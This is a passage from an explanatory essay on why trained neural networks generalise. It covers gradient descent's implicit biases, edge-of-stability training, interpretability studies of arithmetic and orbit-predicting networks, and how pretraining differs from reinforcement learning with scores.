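Gradient descent approaches the widest-margin direction very slowly. Soudry and colleagues showed that the loss falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps, while the distance from that direction usually shrinks only as 1/log t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls to a thousandth of its value, but the distance only halves. They suggest this helps explain why it can be worth training long after the training error reaches zero. The loss on held-out examples may rise during this time, because larger weights make the scores of any remaining mistakes more extreme.

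They also stress that this bias is specific to gradient descent and that Adam changes it. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, also leads to the widest margin, but under a different measure of distance.

The main theorem covers only linear classifiers. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how machine learning research should work, Lyu and Li extended the result in 2020 to deep networks in which scaling all the weights only scales the outputs. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR, the margin kept growing after the networks had fitted the training data. This agrees with Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD improved networks already obtained by guess and check.

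### Small starting weights and strong patterns

Deep networks multiply weights together, and this again changes which fit gradient descent finds. Suppose we replace w1 and w2 in the equation w1 + 2·w2 = 5 with u1² and u2², and train u1 and u2. The predictor can still represent every fit in which neither weight is negative. But if u1 and u2 both start at 0.001 and the steps are very small, training ends with (w1, w2) close to (0, 2.5) instead of (1, 2).

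This happens because the slope for u1 now contains u1 as a factor, and likewise for u2. Each weight therefore grows in proportion to its current size, and w2's proportional growth rate is twice w1's. By the time the prediction reaches 5, w2 has grown by a factor of about 2.5 million and w1 by a factor of about 1,600. If u1 and u2 start at 1, this difference has less time to build up, and training ends near (1.35, 1.82). So small starting values favour sparse solutions, in which most weights are close to zero.

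Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, analyse networks of this kind with any number of layers. Most earlier proofs assumed infinitely small steps, but Bartolomaeus and Rauhut prove a similar result for gradient descent and SGD with steps of a realistic size. They also show that step size shifts the final solution by only a limited amount, which vanishes as the steps shrink.

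For tables of numbers, the equivalent of a sparse solution is a table of low rank. Suppose five people rate five films, and each rating is the person's generosity multiplied by the film's quality. Every row is then a multiple of the same row, so the table has rank one. Adding a second pattern of this kind gives it rank two. A rank-one table of this size depends on only nine independent numbers, so 15 of the 25 ratings are usually enough to work out the rest. Without the assumption of low rank, the missing ratings could be anything.

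A linear network with one hidden layer represents such a table as the product of two tables of weights. If the hidden layer has at least five units, the network can produce any five-by-five table, but gradient descent from small weights tends to find tables of low rank because strong patterns grow faster than weak ones. Suppose the data contain one pattern of strength 3 and one of strength 1, and the network starts with both at strength 0.000001. In the standard idealised model, the first pattern reaches 2.87 by time 3, while the second reaches only 0.0004. The second takes until about time 6.9 to reach half its full strength.

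Simon and colleagues credit this result to Saxe and colleagues (2014). They report a hypothesis that the preference helps generalisation by separating signal from noise. They add that ordinary, nonlinear networks also tend to learn simple functions before complex ones. Small starting weights, more layers, noisier batches and explicit penalties on large weights all strengthen the effect.

In another experiment, which Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network with 200 hidden units learned to match the output of one with only three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by a small constant, its hidden units grew and clustered around the directions of the smaller network's three units. With a large constant, the loss still fell, but the weights hardly moved. The constant determines whether the hidden units adapt to the task, even though it does not change which functions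 the network can represent.

### Tables that guessing cannot complete

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent with guess and check on the problem of completing tables with missing entries. The training data are weighted sums of a table's entries, of which a single known entry is a special case. The network has to match these sums and predict others that the training data do not determine.

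They proved that guess and check gets worse as the hidden layers get wider, until it is no better than drawing one random network and ignoring the data. In a very wide random network, each entry of the table is the sum of a huge number of small random contributions. The entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve, so knowing some of them gives no information about the others. A guessed network would match the known film ratings and fill in the rest at random, much as guessing divided the total at random in the equation with two unknowns.

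For gradient descent, Alexander and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues. It applies to linear networks with two layers of weights, trained in small steps from tiny random starting values, using measurements that capture all low-rank tables about equally well. Under these conditions, gradient descent recovers a low-rank table almost exactly, and the probability of failure shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. Alexander and colleagues believe theirs is the first formal proof of a case in which guess and check is worse than gradient descent.

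The proof is consistent with the earlier results in favour of random choice. Madhow and Wang's limit on the error also rises with width, so it becomes useless if the network grows while the number of examples stays the same. Mingard and colleagues found that random choice worked well in infinitely wide networks, but their inputs were images. Two images of the digit 4 share many pixels, so even a very wide random network tends to treat them alike. In the table problem, each column is the network's response to an input that has nothing in common with the others.

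Depth has the opposite effect. When a network multiplies many random tables together, the product stretches some directions much more than others, so one pattern dominates and the result is nearly always close to rank one. Alexander and colleagues proved that if the true table has rank one, guess and check's probability of failure falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Here the architecture provides the preference that gradient descent provides in wide networks, but this preference is right only because the theorem assumes a table of rank one.

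Their experiments used five-by-five tables of rank one and 15 measurements, with eight runs for each setting. Gradient descent did well at every width for the two types of unit that the theorem covers. It did less well with a third type that the theorem doesn't cover, though guess and check still got worse as width increased. In separate experiments with up to ten layers, guess and check improved with depth. Peleg and Hein had found the opposite for image classifiers, where more layers made guessed networks worse.

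Alexander and colleagues list several gaps in their theory. The theorem on width fixes in advance how closely a guessed network must match the data, so guess and check might still work under a stricter requirement. The theorem on depth also assumes a different way of drawing the random weights, which includes a rescaling that the theorem on width does not.

### Step size and steepness

The learning rate also influences which fit training reaches. In the network with the prediction w2 × w1 × x and a target of 6 for x = 1, the weights (1, 6) and (2, 3) both fit perfectly, but the loss rises more steeply around (1, 6). At a perfect fit, the loss's curvature in the steepest direction, called the sharpness, is w1² + w2², which is 37 for (1, 6) and 13 for (2, 3).

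In a bowl with curvature s, a gradient step with learning rate η moves a point from x to (1 − ηs)x, where x is the position measured from the bottom. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step near (2, 3), where the curvature is 13, leads to −0.3x, which overshoots the bottom but ends closer to it. Near (1, 6), where the curvature is 37, a step leads to −2.7x, nearly tripling the distance. Gradient descent is stable only if the curvature is below 2/η, which is 20 here, so training can settle at (2, 3) but not at (1, 6). A learning rate of 0.05 raises the limit to 40, which allows training to settle at either point.

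Real networks come close to this limit. Simon and colleagues describe experiments by Cohen and colleagues (2021), who trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with gradient descent, using all the examples at every step. For each learning rate, the sharpness rose during training to about 2/η and then stayed near that level. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

If the loss were a perfect bowl, the weights would diverge as soon as the curvature exceeded the limit, but a network's curvature varies from place to place. Suppose the loss is a valley of the form ½ × s(y) × x², where x is the distance from the valley floor, y is the position along the valley, and s(y) is the curvature there. When the curvature exceeds the limit, x jumps from one side of the valley to the other in growing swings. The slope along the valley is ½ × s′(y) × x², where s′(y) is the rate at which the curvature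 changes with y. The jumps in x cancel out on average, but x² is always positive, so every swing pushes y towards a less steep part of the valley, where the swings shrink again. Damian and colleagues worked out this mechanism for general losses.

Cohen and colleagues later developed it into a description of the whole training path in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024). They average out the swings to get a smooth path, the central flow, which follows the slopes of the loss together with a penalty on curvature. According to Simon and colleagues, whose team includes Cohen, this path closely matches the training of realistic networks with several update rules, provided each step uses all the examples.

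The effect on generalisation is less clear. The weights (1, 6) and (2, 3) give the same prediction for every input, so a less steep valley does not by itself make a solution better. Simon and colleagues include among their open questions why the penalty on curvature sometimes improves generalisation. No one can yet explain quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

### Training without random batches

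Small batches also tend to lead to less steep valleys, so the randomness of SGD was long a popular explanation for good generalisation. Geiping and colleagues tested this explanation in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Training normally also alters the photographs at random, for example by cropping them. To remove this randomness as well, they prepared a fixed set of altered photographs ten times the size of the original data set.

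On this collection, SGD reached 95.20% accuracy on test photographs after 117,000 steps. Gradient descent on all the photographs at once reached 88.44% after 3,000 steps. Capping the size of the gradient and adding an explicit penalty to the loss raised this to 95.11%. On the unaltered photographs, the version with both changes scored 89.17%, compared with 84.32% for SGD with standard settings and 90.07% for carefully tuned SGD.

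Good generalisation therefore does not require random batches. But plain gradient descent was clearly worse, and researchers closed the gap with a penalty they had chosen. This supports part of Sutton's argument.

### Measuring the preference

In a large network, nobody can derive the preference from the update rule by hand. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to measure it from the slopes. The equation with two unknowns shows the idea. After one step, the weights are (0.5, 1) and the slopes of the loss are −2.5 and −5. Suppose we add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. Its slopes are 0.5λ and λ, so λ = 5 cancels both slopes of the loss. Stopping after one step gives the same weights as training to the end with this penalty. After the second step, the matching λ is about 1.67, so the effective penalty gets weaker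 as training continues.

Rudoler and colleagues first checked the method on cases with a known answer. It recovered penalties they had added to deep networks, unless the penalties were very large or very small. In linear regression, it recovered the penalty that theory predicts for stopping training early, as well as a predicted effect of step size.

They then applied it to dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training, in networks that classify MNIST digits. The theory for linear models links dropout to a penalty on squared weights. The simplest such penalty, with one λ for all weights, explained only a small part of the slopes even with the best-fitting λ. When they retrained the networks with this penalty instead of dropout, test performance did not recover. The method can confirm existing theories, but it has not yet identified what dropout favours, even in networks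 far smaller than a language model.

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these will grow into a scientific theory of deep learning, which they propose to call learning mechanics. The theory would predict averages such as the test loss or the sharpness from the architecture, the data and the update rule, much as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. One part of it is already useful in practice. If engineers scale the starting weights and the learning rate in the right way, a learning rate that works well for a small network also works well for a much wider one, so they need less trial and error to choose it.

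The belief that training favours simple functions is widespread, but researchers have made it precise only in very specific settings. They don't yet know whether deep networks minimise any single measure of complexity, and if so, which one. The theorems about margins, sparse weights and low rank might be special cases of a general rule, or they might have little to do with why a language model generalises.

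### Preferences that lead to the wrong answer

Sutton's claim that generalisation can be good or bad is better supported. In the earlier example of cats all photographed on sofas, gradient descent can arrive at the wrong rule. Suppose the first input is 1 if the photograph shows a cat, and the second is 3 if it shows a sofa, because the sofa takes up more of the picture. Each photograph of a cat has the inputs (1, 3) and a target of 1, while all the others have the inputs (0, 0) and a target of 0. Gradient descent from zero ends at the weights (0.1, 0.3), which give a cat in a garden a score of 0.1 and a dog on a sofa a score of 0.9. The weights (1, 0), which ignore the sofa, fit the training photographs equally well and would score both correctly.

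Researchers call this reliance on a superficial feature shortcut learning. Here the preference for small weights causes it, because the larger signal needs less weight. The preference for strong patterns makes it worse. If we write the weights as squares and start them close to zero, training ends near (0, 0.33), and the cat in the garden scores almost zero. Adding photographs of cats in other places would help, but adding more of the same kind would not.

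Sutton's example of bad generalisation is that training on something new often interferes catastrophically with what a network has already learned. He gives no evidence in the interview, but the equation with two unknowns shows how it happens. After training on the first example, the weights are (1, 2). Suppose training continues on only a second example, with inputs (1, 1) and target 5. Gradient descent raises both weights by the same amount and ends at (2, 3). This fits the new example, but the prediction for the old one is now 8 instead of 5.

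The weights (5, 0) fit both examples perfectly, and gradient descent would have found these weights if it had trained on both together. Ordinary training largely avoids the problem by mixing all its data. The problem is much more serious for the systems Sutton wants, which keep learning from new experience as it arrives.

When gradient descent had only the first example, it preferred (1, 2) to (5, 0), which also fit, and that preference turned out to be wrong. The selection claim is therefore false if it means that training treats all fitting networks alike, and the theorems on margins and low rank identify conditions under which training's preference leads to good generalisation. The claim is still right that the preference does not depend on whether the network will be right about new cases, and the preference helps when the task happens to suit it.

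Sutton would say that trained networks generalise because researchers make sure they do. Researchers choose the learning rate, the size of the starting weights and the update rule, partly by checking which choices do well on held-out data, and all three affect the result even in an example with two weights. But Sutton goes too far when he says there is no other explanation. Simon and colleagues point out that quite different architectures often perform about equally well when given the same amount of data and computation and similar training recipes. Image generators with different architectures even produce nearly identical pictures from the same random input. Such close agreement would be surprising if good generalisation depended mainly on researchers adjusting each design until it worked.

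## Do trained networks hold general rules or a store of tricks that worked?

The content claim holds that a trained network keeps the particular behaviour that worked in training. A test score doesn't show how a network reached its answers, and two image generators can produce nearly identical pictures through different computations. To check the claim, researchers therefore have to examine the network's internal calculations or find problems on which a general rule and a collection of special cases would give different answers.

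Here, a network holds a general rule if it uses one internal mechanism for many inputs, including inputs that did not occur in training. A table of 800 photographs with their labels doesn't qualify, because each entry applies to only one photograph. Researchers can test for such a mechanism by disabling it and seeing which answers go wrong. A rule can be more or less general, since a mechanism may handle a hundred inputs or all of them.

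### Addition on a circle

The best-understood case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 8 + 7 makes 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this on a clock with 113 hours. They showed the network the answers for about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

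The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. This delay is an example of grokking. Nanda and colleagues traced the network's calculation through its weights.

They found that it turns each number into a position on a circle and adds the angles. On an ordinary clock each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.5 and −0.87 for 240°, and −0.87 and −0.5 for 210°. It combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

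cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

Here the first gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. These are the cosine and sine of 90°, the position of 3 on the clock. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The answer 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 both score 0.87.

That is a narrow lead, and on a clock with 113 hours it would shrink to about 0.0015. The network widens the lead by using several circles with different step sizes. Suppose a second circle moves 150° per hour. Here 3 again scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives 3 a total of 2, while the best wrong answers, 1 and 5, get 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five circles. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best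 wrong answer scores about 2.6.

Disabling parts of the network confirmed this. Deleting everything from the final scores except the five circles' contributions cut the loss by 70%. Blocking the signals that carry the circles to the output made the network do worse than random guessing.

They also removed the five circles' contributions at different stages of training to track how the method developed. For the first 1,400 passes, this barely affected performance on the training pairs, because the network was memorising them. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it harmed that performance more and more, although the intact network's loss on new pairs hardly changed. The circles were therefore largely in place before accuracy on new pairs jumped, much as the relevant weights on the sparse parity task grew before accuracy rose. The jump came between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the memorised answers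 faded.

The memorised answers faded because of weight decay, a training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The circles need less total weight than the memorised answers, so weight decay favours the circles. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the networks never grokked, and with enough training data they generalised without a delay. The researchers' choices therefore helped determine whether the network found the rule. But the content claim is false for the trained network, because training used only 3,830 sums and produced a method that works for all 12,769.

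Later studies found the same trigonometry in other networks, including an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures (*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, 2026). But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms.

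Multiplication on a clock looked less tidy at first, because the networks seemed to use all frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to an analysis tool suited to addition. A better tool showed that the network converts multiplication into addition. With a modulus of 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, and then repeat. So 4 is the fourth power and 5 is the fifth. Adding the exponents gives 9, which is 3 on a cycle of six, and the third power is 6. This is correct, because 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. A network can therefore seem to hold a patchwork of tricks when it follows a rule that researchers haven't recognised.

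### Arithmetic in language models

A small network that only adds on a clock might be a special case. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism behind ordinary arithmetic in four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, which has about eight billion weights. The models had learned arithmetic only from general training on text, and had to complete problems such as "226 − 68 =" without intermediate steps.

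The researchers ran the model on one problem while replacing the activity of a single component with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. If the answer changed a lot, that component mattered. The components that mattered accounted for 96% of the model's performance. A few of them copied the two numbers and the operation to the last position in the text, where the layers in the second half of the network then produced the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the answer.

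Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the important neurons to at least one recognisable pattern. One neuron was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of all the numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises every number that ends in 8, and a third raises the numbers from 140 to 165. Then only 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68, gets all three increases. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

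Removing neurons showed that the patterns contribute to the answers. Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy more on problems that fit the pattern than on other problems. The average drop was only 29% from a starting accuracy of 95%, because several patterns support each answer. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models, removing 25 neurons per layer that were relevant to a problem brought accuracy close to zero.

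A method like the one children learn would work for every pair of numbers, but the model's bag of heuristics sometimes fails. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, contrary to what the researchers first suspected. But those neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker.

This is the best evidence so far for a store of tricks, but it doesn't support the content claim as stated. About 26,000 subtractions with numbers up to 1,000 have an answer between 150 and 180. A neuron that responds to all of them is a small general rule under the definition above, rather than a record of one subtraction that worked. The model combines many such rules where a single one would do. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, and the rest also mattered for at least one other operation.

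Nikankin and colleagues place the mechanism between a robust algorithm and memorisation. They found that the heuristics in Pythia-6.9B built up gradually over training, with no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method or were being replaced by a better one. However, they only examined Pythia once it was already fairly good at arithmetic. In modular addition, by contrast, the rule displaced the memorised answers.

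Nikankin and colleagues also point out that they defined the patterns by eye, so they could have missed a larger scheme that the patterns belong to. The case of multiplication makes this a serious possibility. The response of a neuron that fires for even numbers is a wave with a period of two, and other researchers had already found wave-like features in language models trained further on addition. Nikankin and colleagues consider those features only part of the mechanism. The way the models read numbers may matter too. Llama3-8B receives any number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, which makes it hard for the model to work digit by digit as people do. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may calculate differently.

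### Orbits without gravity

Some data fit more than one general rule. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his law also answers questions unrelated to the shape of an orbit. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network trained to predict orbits learns Newton's law.

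Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences, each describing a different solar system. Its predictions of planets' positions in new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points in our solar system. Its force predictions for the other points were poor.

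For a larger test, they trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that described its predictions. The program found a different formula in each of five samples, and none was close to Newton's. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and left out distance. The program found the correct law every time when it was run on a comparison model that received the true masses and relative positions.

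Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics. Their test measures how a network extends what it has learned to a new task. This is a demanding standard, because a network could represent a useful quantity and still not use it during further training.

They found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Networks trained on 20 million games nearly always proposed legal moves. But when the researchers trained these networks on new questions about the board, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When asked to reconstruct the board, one network often got some of the pieces wrong, yet its board allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The original training task was to predict the next move, so a network could do well without distinguishing such boards.

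*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the network's failure to learn the law of gravity partly to how Vafa and colleagues had presented the data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training the network had no information about which positions were close together. Even after training, its internal map of space was crude, and a circular orbit appeared in it as four fuzzy clouds. Gravity depends on distance, so a network that can't recover distances reliably can't calculate it.

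Liu and colleagues instead used a simpler set of orbits with the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the past positions during training, because small errors otherwise build up when the network continues an orbit from its own predictions. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. Two are enough in principle, since over a short interval Δt

next position = current position + last movement + acceleration × Δt²,

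and the acceleration comes from the force.

When the network could use only two past positions, the researchers could explain 99.9% of the variation in the force from its internal activity. With 100 positions they could explain only about 90%, but they could now read the measurements of the ellipse, such as its length and width, almost perfectly. The same kind of network therefore learned something like Newton's rule or something like Kepler's, depending on how many past positions it could use.

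Finding a quantity in a network's activity does not prove that the network uses it, and the method finds only quantities that somebody thought to look for. But the result makes it harder to treat the absence of Newton's law as proof that there is no rule. An ellipse is a general description of an orbit, and the networks that encoded it predicted positions further ahead more accurately than those that did not.

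### One skull, two networks

The most direct challenge to gradient descent comes from a comparison with Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by trial and error. Each visitor saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and received mutated offspring to choose from. There was no target, and people followed whatever they found interesting. A small neural network generated each picture by calculating each pixel's colour from its position, and evolution changed both the network's weights and its wiring.

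In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took an evolved network that draws a skull. They rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing what it computes, then used SGD to train a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to draw the same picture. The two skulls look effectively identical. Since a pixel's position is the only input, the networks agree on practically every input they can receive.

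Two networks can draw the same symmetric face in different ways. One calculates the left eye and the right eye separately. The other starts from a quantity that is the same on both sides, such as the square of the distance from the midline, so one calculation produces both eyes. Changing a weight may move only one eye in the first network, but it moves both in the second.

The evolved skull network resembles the second case. Symmetry appears in its early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. Changing one weight opens or closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the network trained with SGD, symmetry appears only in the last layer, and changing any weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues call this organisation fractured, because information about one concept is split into disconnected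 pieces, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect one another. Looking at single neurons and weights might have hidden some order in the SGD network, so they also examined combinations of neurons and changed many weights at once, but the network still looked disorganised.

On this evidence, trial and error produced the better-organised network, even though gradient descent is faster and more accurate. But the use of gradients was not the only difference between the two procedures. SGD had to match one fixed picture, while the evolved network had developed over many generations with no fixed goal. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that Picbreeder's search is superior, and they expect evolution towards a single target to produce the same disorder. That expectation agrees with Whitelam and colleagues' proof that small mutations, selected by the loss, follow gradient descent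 on average.

A plausible explanation is that Picbreeder's visitors in effect selected for networks that vary well, as well as for the current picture. If every mutation of a skull is a mess, it has no attractive offspring and its line ends. SGD is given a finished picture to copy, and that task doesn't favour a network that would vary well. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the breeding with AI models in place of the visitors. In the one skull it analysed, changes to single weights mostly left a recognisable skull, unlike in the SGD network, but the features were less neatly separated than in the human-bred skull.

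A network's wiring also affects what training finds. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the evolved network's connections, gave the weights new random values, and trained them with a gradient method. The resulting network was partly organised, with many symmetric features. They got a similar effect by repeatedly removing duplicate neurons from a fully connected network, which reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343. This worked only near a certain number of layers, which differed from picture to picture, and other ways of removing the same number of weights did not help. Gradient descent can therefore find well-organised solutions, but in these experiments it needed a suitable structure and never matched the evolved original.

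None of this shows directly that the fractured network generalises worse. It was trained on every pixel, so there was no new input to test it on. Kumar and colleagues argue that the disorder would matter when a network has to extend what it has learned, for instance to draw a different skull. Their argument is reasonable, but the evidence consists of three small pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple), and each evolved network is a rare success from a huge number of attempts.

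### Similarities between separately trained models

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large networks are becoming more alike. A network's internal activity places every input at a point in a space with many dimensions. As image models and text models get larger, they become more similar in which inputs they place close together. Huh and colleagues suggest that the models are converging on a shared statistical picture of reality. If training kept whichever tricks happened to work first, one might expect separately trained networks to end up with different ones.

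The strength of this agreement depends on the measure used. Two models might both place a photograph of a cat nearest to one of a tiger, but disagree about whether a lorry or a tree is further from the cat. They would agree on near neighbours but not on the overall arrangement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, note that the evidence for convergence comes from near neighbours, while the hypothesis is about the whole arrangement. Critics had found that after a statistical correction, agreement on neighbours still grew with model size, but the growth in a broader measure largely disappeared. Shi and colleagues show that the correction itself can remove this growth, so the question remains open.

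Some of the similarity between models' internal activity doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, using a common measure on which 1 means the same arrangement. Models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained ones scored 0.612. The study attributes much of the similarity to the shared architecture. It also found that the models' internal activity was most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

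Similarity between models is therefore weak evidence about the content claim. It counts against the idea that each network holds its own accidental collection of tricks, but models that learn from similar text could easily pick up the same ones. Nikankin and colleagues found bags of heuristics in all four language models they studied. Conversely, as the two skulls show, networks with the same behaviour can be organised quite differently inside.

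### What new problems can show

Most people judge a model by its answers, so the natural test of whether it has learned a general rule is a problem it has not seen before, which requires knowing what was in its training data. Nanda and colleagues had a complete list of the 3,830 training sums, and Vafa and colleagues simulated every orbit themselves. Outsiders usually have no such list for a commercial language model, and Sutton objected on this ground to treating success on Olympiad problems as generalisation. If a benchmark problem or a close variant was in the training text, the model may have recalled the answer instead of working it out.

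If a network solves a problem that is certainly new, it can't have stored the answer, but this doesn't show how widely its method applies. A new problem can be an unseen case of a familiar task or a different task. The orbit model did very well on new solar systems but poorly on a new question about them. Testing it only on unseen solar systems can't show whether it learned Kepler's rule or Newton's, because both predict the orbit.

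Failures can be more informative when they follow a pattern. Kumar and colleagues told GPT-3, a language model from 2020, that they had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and asked how many things that made. It answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. Addition shouldn't depend on what is being counted, so they infer that GPT-3 used different mechanisms for the two questions. Three trials of each question are weak evidence, and they acknowledge that such failures become rarer in larger models. They add that a fractured network can still give the right output everywhere, as their network that copies the skull image does. So even if newer models stopped making these errors, that wouldn't prove they have a single mechanism for counting.

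In their Othello experiments, Vafa and colleagues trained their networks to answer three further questions about a game, such as whether there were more black or white pieces on the board. The networks whose earlier predictions had followed the actual board more closely learned to answer these questions better. The comparison covers only five types of network and one game, but it suggests that networks with almost equally good scores on their original task can differ in how much of what they learned they can reuse.

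## Which parts of training a modern AI system really are trial and error?

A network that learns clock arithmetic receives the right answer with every training sum. A modern chatbot learns partly this way and partly from scores alone. Developers usually train it on a huge collection of text, then on sample conversations, and then on its own answers, which a program or another model grades. The proposal claim (training tries changes without knowing beforehand which will help) and the feedback claim (training learns only how well each attempt did) hold at some of these stages but not others.

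### Text and demonstrations

In the first stage, called pretraining, the model predicts the next word of existing texts (strictly, the next token, which is a word or piece of a word). Suppose a text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". After "is", the model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities, say 0.2 for Paris, 0.5 for London and 0.3 for Rome. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the word that follows in the text. Based on the slopes of the loss, training pushes the score for Paris up by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the score for London down by 0.5 and the score for Rome down by 0.3, all multiplied by the learning rate. Backpropagation converts these pushes into a change for every weight.

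Both claims are false of pretraining. The text supplies the correct next word, so each correction raises the probability of that word and lowers the probability of every alternative. The model also writes nothing during pretraining that someone could grade. It reads the real text up to each word and predicts what comes next.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses the same loss and the same update, so both claims are false here too. The texts are now examples of good answers, written by people or by a stronger model (in which case researchers call it distillation).

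### Learning from scores

In reinforcement learning on a mathematics problem, the model first writes an answer, choosing each word at random according to its current probabilities. A checker compares the final result with the known solution and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Training then makes answers that scored 1 more probable. When a program can't check the answer, the score often comes from another model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

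The goal is to raise the average score, which is the sum over all possible answers of

probability of the answer × score of the answer.

The model's weights affect only the probabilities, so the checker can be any program, including one that has no slopes. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. The slope of the average score is therefore the average, over answers drawn from the model, of

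score × slope of the logarithm of the answer's probability.

This gives policy-gradient learning, which samples an answer, scores it, uses backpropagation to compute how each weight affects the logarithm of the answer's probability, and moves the weights in the direction that raises it, in proportion to the score. Each sample gives a noisy estimate of the slope, but the estimates are right on average, as they are for the random batches in SGD.

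The feedback claim is true of this procedure, because a score of 0 gives no hint of the right answer. The proposal claim is true of the answers, which the model generates with no guarantee that they will pass, but it is false of the weights, because once the answer and its score are known, the training algorithm calculates the change to every weight.

### Why the model must already succeed sometimes

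Suppose the model must now generate its own answer to the question about France, with the same probabilities as before. It outputs "Paris" with probability 0.2 and gets a reward of 1. The push on the score for Paris is then 0.8, as in pretraining. The other 80% of the time it outputs a wrong answer, which gets a reward of 0 and changes nothing. The average push on the right answer is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, compared with 0.8 when the text supplies the answer.

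If the right answer has probability p, the average push towards it is p(1 − p) under reinforcement learning and 1 − p when training supplies the answer. The second push is 1/p times as large as the first, which is 5 times when p is 0.2 and 1,000 times when p is 0.001.

The factor shrinks again as the model improves. If a single adjustable number sets p and the steps are small, raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 takes about three times as long when training on scores as when training on the answer. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 130 times as long on scores as on the answer, and nearly all of the training on scores is spent while successes are still rare.

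Widely used methods compare several answers to the same question. GRPO, for example, samples a group of answers and subtracts the group's average score from each one's score, so wrong answers become less probable whenever others in the group are right. Subtracting a fixed baseline reduces noise but leaves the average push at p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a right answer. GRPO in its original form also divides by the spread of the scores, which strengthens the push from rare successes. But a group with only wrong answers provides no information. With eight answers per group, that happens 17% of the time at p = 0.2 and 99% of the time at p = 0.001.

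Long answers often have a small chance of being right, even when no single step is difficult. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole solution about once in a thousand attempts. Training on a demonstration pushes every correct step by 0.5, while training on a score for the final result pushes each step by about 0.0005 on average.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, encountered this problem when training a model with 11 billion weights on a card game. Every run that applied reinforcement learning directly failed, because the model produced long, rambling text from which the checker could not extract an answer. Reinforcement learning worked after some fine-tuning on examples. They note that DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model, didn't need this preparation, and attribute the difference to the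 base model.

### New abilities or better odds?

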